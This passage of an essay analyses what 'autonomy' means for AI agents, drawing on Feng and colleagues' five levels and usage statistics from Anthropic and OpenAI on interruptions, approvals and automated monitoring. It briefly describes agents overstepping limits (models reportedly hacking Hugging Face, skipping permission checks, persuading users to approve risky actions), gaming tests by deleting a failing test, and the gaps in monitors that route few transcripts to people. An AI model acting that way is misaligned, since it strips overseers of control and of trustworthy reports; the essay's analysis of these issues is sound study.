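The agent searches the code and asks the user for permission to run the tests, which she gives. A minute later she sees it editing the wrong file, so she interrupts it and names the right one. When it finishes, she reads the changes before accepting them.

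Whether each contribution comes before or during the run depends on how long the run is, as it did for the rovers.

| Human contribution | Run is one action | Run is one task | Run is the model's whole deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Before | Before | Before |
| Standing instructions | Before | Before | Before, except for later changes |
| The request | Before | Before | During |
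| Approval of a command | Before | During | During |
| Interruption | During, if it stops the action partway | During | During |
| Final review | After | After, unless she sends the work back | During |

If the run is a single action, the agent ran the tests without intervention, because the programmer approved the command before it started. By that standard, an agent that had to ask permission for every action would still perform each one fully autonomously. It usually makes more sense to treat the whole task as the run, since the task is what the programmer handed over. If the run is the whole deployment, thousands of requests arrive during it, but a user who says what the job is doesn't do part of it, just as a taxi passenger who gives the destination doesn't do any of the driving.

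### Messages, memory and updates

Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, distinguishes a system's user, who sets its tasks, from the environment in which it carries them out. In a taxi it is easy to tell the passenger from the traffic, but a coding agent receives input from both its user and its environment as text. The programmer's request, an error message and a colleague's note in a file all end up in the text that the model continues. If the note warns people not to change a certain function before March, it may affect the agent as much as a message from the programmer would. But the colleague was not supervising the agent, so the note is more like part of the environment, as a road sign is for a taxi.

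Messages that the user sends during the task are harder to classify, because many of them both clarify the job and do part of it. If the programmer writes that customers should see their own local date, she is clarifying the job. If she writes that the mistake is in a particular file, she is doing part of the job, so her message is an intervention.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some evidence on why users interrupt agents. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. A count of interruptions therefore includes some in which the user did not help with the work.

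Stored memory turns interventions in one task into preparation for later ones. If the agent saves a note of the programmer's correction on Monday and reads it before a new task on Tuesday, the correction is an intervention in Monday's run but part of what people settled beforehand for Tuesday's. The agent may also save notes about things it found out for itself, and after a few months these could be hard to separate from people's corrections.

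If a developer trains a new version of a model on records of past sessions, the corrections people made in those sessions shape how the new version handles other people's code. Whether the update counts as human intervention during a run depends on whether the product or a particular version of the model is being judged. The product keeps its name and users, so its run continues and the update is an intervention in it. When a particular version is being judged, the update ends one run and starts another.

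### Five levels of user involvement

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang rank agents by the role each agent's design gives the user. They illustrate all five levels with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises documents |
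| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views, and the user can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles it can't get past, such as a missing password, or for approval of consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

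The agent in the invoices example doesn't fit neatly into one row. Its request for permission to run the tests belongs at Level 4, but a user who can step in and redirect it has more influence than an approver.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's agency depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it calculates all day unsupervised. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, but regularly stops to ask its user for advice, has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

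The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels of the example, so autonomy in this sense is the designer's choice, not a capability of the model. The programmer could make a similar choice by setting her agent to run commands without asking. The agent would become more autonomous but no better at fixing invoices. This use of the on-line criterion is consistent, and it is useful because a company can decide how much to involve its users without waiting for a better model.

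Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure the levels that again depends on the agent's capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is too low, she adds the kind of help a Level 4 user would give, then the kind a Level 3 user would give, and so on until the agent reaches the required rate. An agent designed to work entirely alone, but bad at its job, might be rated Level 2. The procedure measures how much help the agent needs, while the definition concerns how much involvement its designers planned, and the two can differ, as they can for a taxi.

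They also allow the user to be another AI system. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the chatbot checked every step, the medical agent would have little autonomy on their scale, even though no person was involved in the checking. It would have a great deal of autonomy by the on-line criterion, which counts only human intervention. A company could use software for every approver, and each agent would stay at Level 4 even though people had no part in the system's work.

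### How much people supervise agents in practice

In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

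Turn length measures how long an agent works without on-line intervention, so it resembles a robot's neglect time, and it likewise depends on things other than independence. A model that runs twice as fast could do the same repair in a turn half as long, with no more help. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that the product's users were changing quickly. The increase in turn length was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could work alone for longer than users let them. If that is right, it supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy depends on choices as well as capability.

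By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to users no longer checking each step and instead watching for trouble.

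Automatic approval replaces many decisions during a run with one decision before it. This removes a kind of on-line intervention, but not necessarily on-line supervision. A user who turns it on may keep watching closely or walk away, and the approval figures can't distinguish the two. The higher interruption rate is decent evidence that some of these users are watching, though Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

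The study also covered nearly a million single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper limits. People appeared to be involved in 67% of actions in the more complex work, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks. Approving every step of a program that writes another program would take far longer than approving a one-line change.

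OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts human interventions in agents' work on its own researchers' tasks. Over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

The figure counts the on-line interventions that occurred, whether or not they were needed. OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering. This is probably true, but some researchers may have stepped in when the agent would have managed alone. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. For an agent working on one task, those decisions are pre-behavioural supervision, which the figure doesn't include.

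People at OpenAI can't watch all of the agents' work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour. If researchers did nothing but watch agents, one at a time, they could cover about a third of that time (1/3.1 ≈ 32%).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's work on developing AI, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company recognises the risk of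 using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

This percentage combines both kinds of supervision. A high-level prompt leaves more open before the run than a detailed one, and a person who only supervises intervenes less during the run than one who works alongside Claude. The next level of the scale combines even more changes, since an AI system would identify the problem, solve it and deploy the solution without a person. Anthropic says Claude has not reached this level in any area it measured. A company could well make one of these changes without the others, for example by letting Claude choose problems while people kept approving its solutions.

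Outsiders struggle to check such figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal evidence when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

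### Supervision by software

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another program reviews transcripts of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. The system therefore sends at most about one transcript in a million to a person, though employees may be watching some of the agents they assigned tasks to.

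When the monitor blocks an action, no person intervenes during the run. People chose beforehand what the monitor should look for, much as planners mark the zones that ENav keeps Perseverance out of. By the on-line criterion, an agent under constant automatic monitoring can therefore be fully autonomous. The monitor can stop only the kinds of thing its makers designed it to detect, whereas an attentive person may notice something that nobody anticipated. Still, the monitor might stop more harmful actions than a tired employee would, so calling the agent fully autonomous may sound wrong to someone who cares mainly about safety.

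Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking whether oversight keeps up as AI takes over more research. It may not keep up without deliberate effort. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review now limits Anthropic's work. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers or review less carefully, and only the last makes its agents more autonomous.

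### Behaviour that nobody wrote line by line

Whether a coding agent is independent of its designers depends on how strict the design-independence criterion is. Kim and colleagues require only that people leave open how to reach the goal. The agent easily meets this requirement because the programmer asked for correct dates, and neither she nor the model's developer specified which files to search or what to change in them.

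Russell and Norvig's version is harder to apply. The agent read the firm's code and found that the page was using the server's time zone, which the agent's developer could not have known. But the agent learned how to program and how time zones work in training, not from its percepts during the task. Nor did this knowledge come from its designer, as the clock's information about Australia did, because the engineers who trained the model may not know half of the programming languages it can use. It came from millions of people who wrote for other reasons. How autonomous the agent is under this version therefore depends on whether training counts as part of its own experience. If it does, the agent relies very little on its designer's knowledge, but if training is only preparation, the agent relies heavily on what others gave it.

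The coding agent does badly on the philosophical version of the test, which concerns goals. The programmer gave it the goal of fixing the dates, and training gave it the disposition to take on users' goals. In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, strong autonomy requires a system that can rebuild the standards by which it evaluates its actions, not just adjust a few parameters. A coding agent can drop a plan that fails its tests, but fixing the code normally doesn't change the model's weights.

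Training can strongly influence an agent's habits and how much supervision it receives, though it doesn't dictate particular replies. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In the study, Claude Code asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy but acknowledges that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

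Anthropic is partly responsible for the limit because it deliberately trained this habit. It decided beforehand that the agent should consult people during the run, so more pre-behavioural supervision produced more on-line supervision. Mindell's thesis that autonomy moves human decisions to an earlier time doesn't cover this case, because here the earlier decision brings a person back in later. Anthropic still couldn't have predicted what Claude would ask about a stranger's invoices.

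### When agents exceed their instructions

In 2026, AI companies found agents going beyond what anyone had authorised. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions OpenAI models that hacked the startup Hugging Face. Such behaviour does not necessarily prove autonomy, because an agent may do what its makers didn't want without governing itself.

But people can determine a machine's behaviour without intending it. Suppose an official setting up the benefits calculator had typed 5 instead of 0.5. A claimant who earned €500 would get €600 − 5 × (€500 − €200) = −€900, so the program would bill €900 to someone it was meant to support. Nobody would have wanted that result, but it would follow entirely from what the official typed.

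A coding agent's mistakes can have a similar explanation. If a programmer tells it to make all the tests pass, it may delete the one that fails, which satisfies her literal request. Researchers call a related problem in training reward hacking, which *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) describes as achieving high rewards through unintended behaviour. If the developer rewarded the model whenever its code passed the tests, the model may have learned to treat a missing test as equivalent to a passed one.

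The programmer could investigate by repeating the task with an explicit instruction to leave the tests alone. If the agent obeys, she had specified the task imperfectly in her original request. If it deletes the test anyway, her request wasn't the problem, but the developer may have specified the reward imperfectly during training, and could check by training another version with a different reward.

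The agent still found a way to satisfy its instructions that nobody had chosen for it, which is a sign of autonomy about means by Kim and colleagues' standard. A brilliant repair would have been equally good evidence of this autonomy, though unwelcome results like this one attract more attention.

Autonomy about goals would require different evidence. The agent would need to pursue something that the request, the standing instructions and the rewards in training didn't explain, and to keep pursuing it even when it conflicted with them. This would be hard to show, because nobody has a complete list of what training taught a large model. An aim with no apparent source might have come from a few thousand forgotten pages of the training data. An aim can also govern an agent's behaviour without being its own in the philosophical sense, as with people whose values others installed.

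An agent that bypasses a permission check gains autonomy in one sense, because it acts without a human decision that its designers meant to require. Feng and colleagues' definition does not cover this, because it concerns how an agent is designed to operate. An agent designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even when it skips an approval. They evidently use the first sense elsewhere, when they worry that an agent whose objectives conflict with its user's might persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions and so "gain more autonomy". Anyone investigating such an incident would want to know both how much supervision the designers planned and how much the agent actually had.

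### What "fully" means in the case against fully autonomous AI

Adewumi and colleagues argue against letting AI become fully autonomous. They borrow three levels of autonomy from a 1990 paper by Zeigler. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that others have set, one at the middle level also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the highest level develops its own objectives. They define fully autonomous AI as AI at the highest level that has no responsible human oversight. This definition therefore combines the philosophical version of design-independence with the on-line criterion.

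Feng and colleagues also call their Level 5 agent fully autonomous, but they mean only that it works without user involvement. An agent that writes the assigned report on the American economy by itself is fully autonomous in their sense but not in Adewumi and colleagues' sense, because somebody else chose the subject.

Only some of Adewumi and colleagues' arguments need the stronger sense of autonomy, which is independence about goals. Their warning that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one disastrous for humanity does need it, and they cite Totschnig's argument that such a change is possible. Oversight matters in this case because preparation can't be trusted to prevent the change. But they also hold that autonomous weapons at the middle level would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsibly oversaw them. Those weapons would pursue objectives that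 people had set, so the danger would come from their power and the lack of oversight.

They also argue that models pick up human faults, such as prejudice and deceptiveness, from their training data, and that some of these faults may appear only after deployment. This is a good reason to keep watching a model, but the problem here is that the model depends too closely on what people put into it. A model that sorts job applications can inherit an old prejudice without having any objectives of its own.

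Adewumi and colleagues demand responsible human oversight, and they say explicitly that they don't oppose autonomous AI as such. Their proposal would apparently permit a system that set its own objectives, provided that people oversaw it properly. They object to the loss of human supervision during operation, and they treat a system's independence in setting goals as a reason why that loss would be worse.

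Mitchell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in another 2025 paper, which Anthropic's study summarises as arguing that risk rises with autonomy. Feng and colleagues give a reason for caution about banning only the top level, Level 5. A Level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after a single click of approval may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent that needs no click. They also say Level 5 might be justified when a user who doesn't understand very complex information could make the result worse by interfering, or when an agent runs in a sealed test environment and can do little harm outside it as long as the seal holds.

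Their distinction between autonomy and agency suggests another limit to the case for a ban. An agent that can only use a calculator is at Level 5 if nobody can redirect it while it works, but it could hardly threaten anyone. The case against unsupervised agents therefore also depends on what they could do with their tools.
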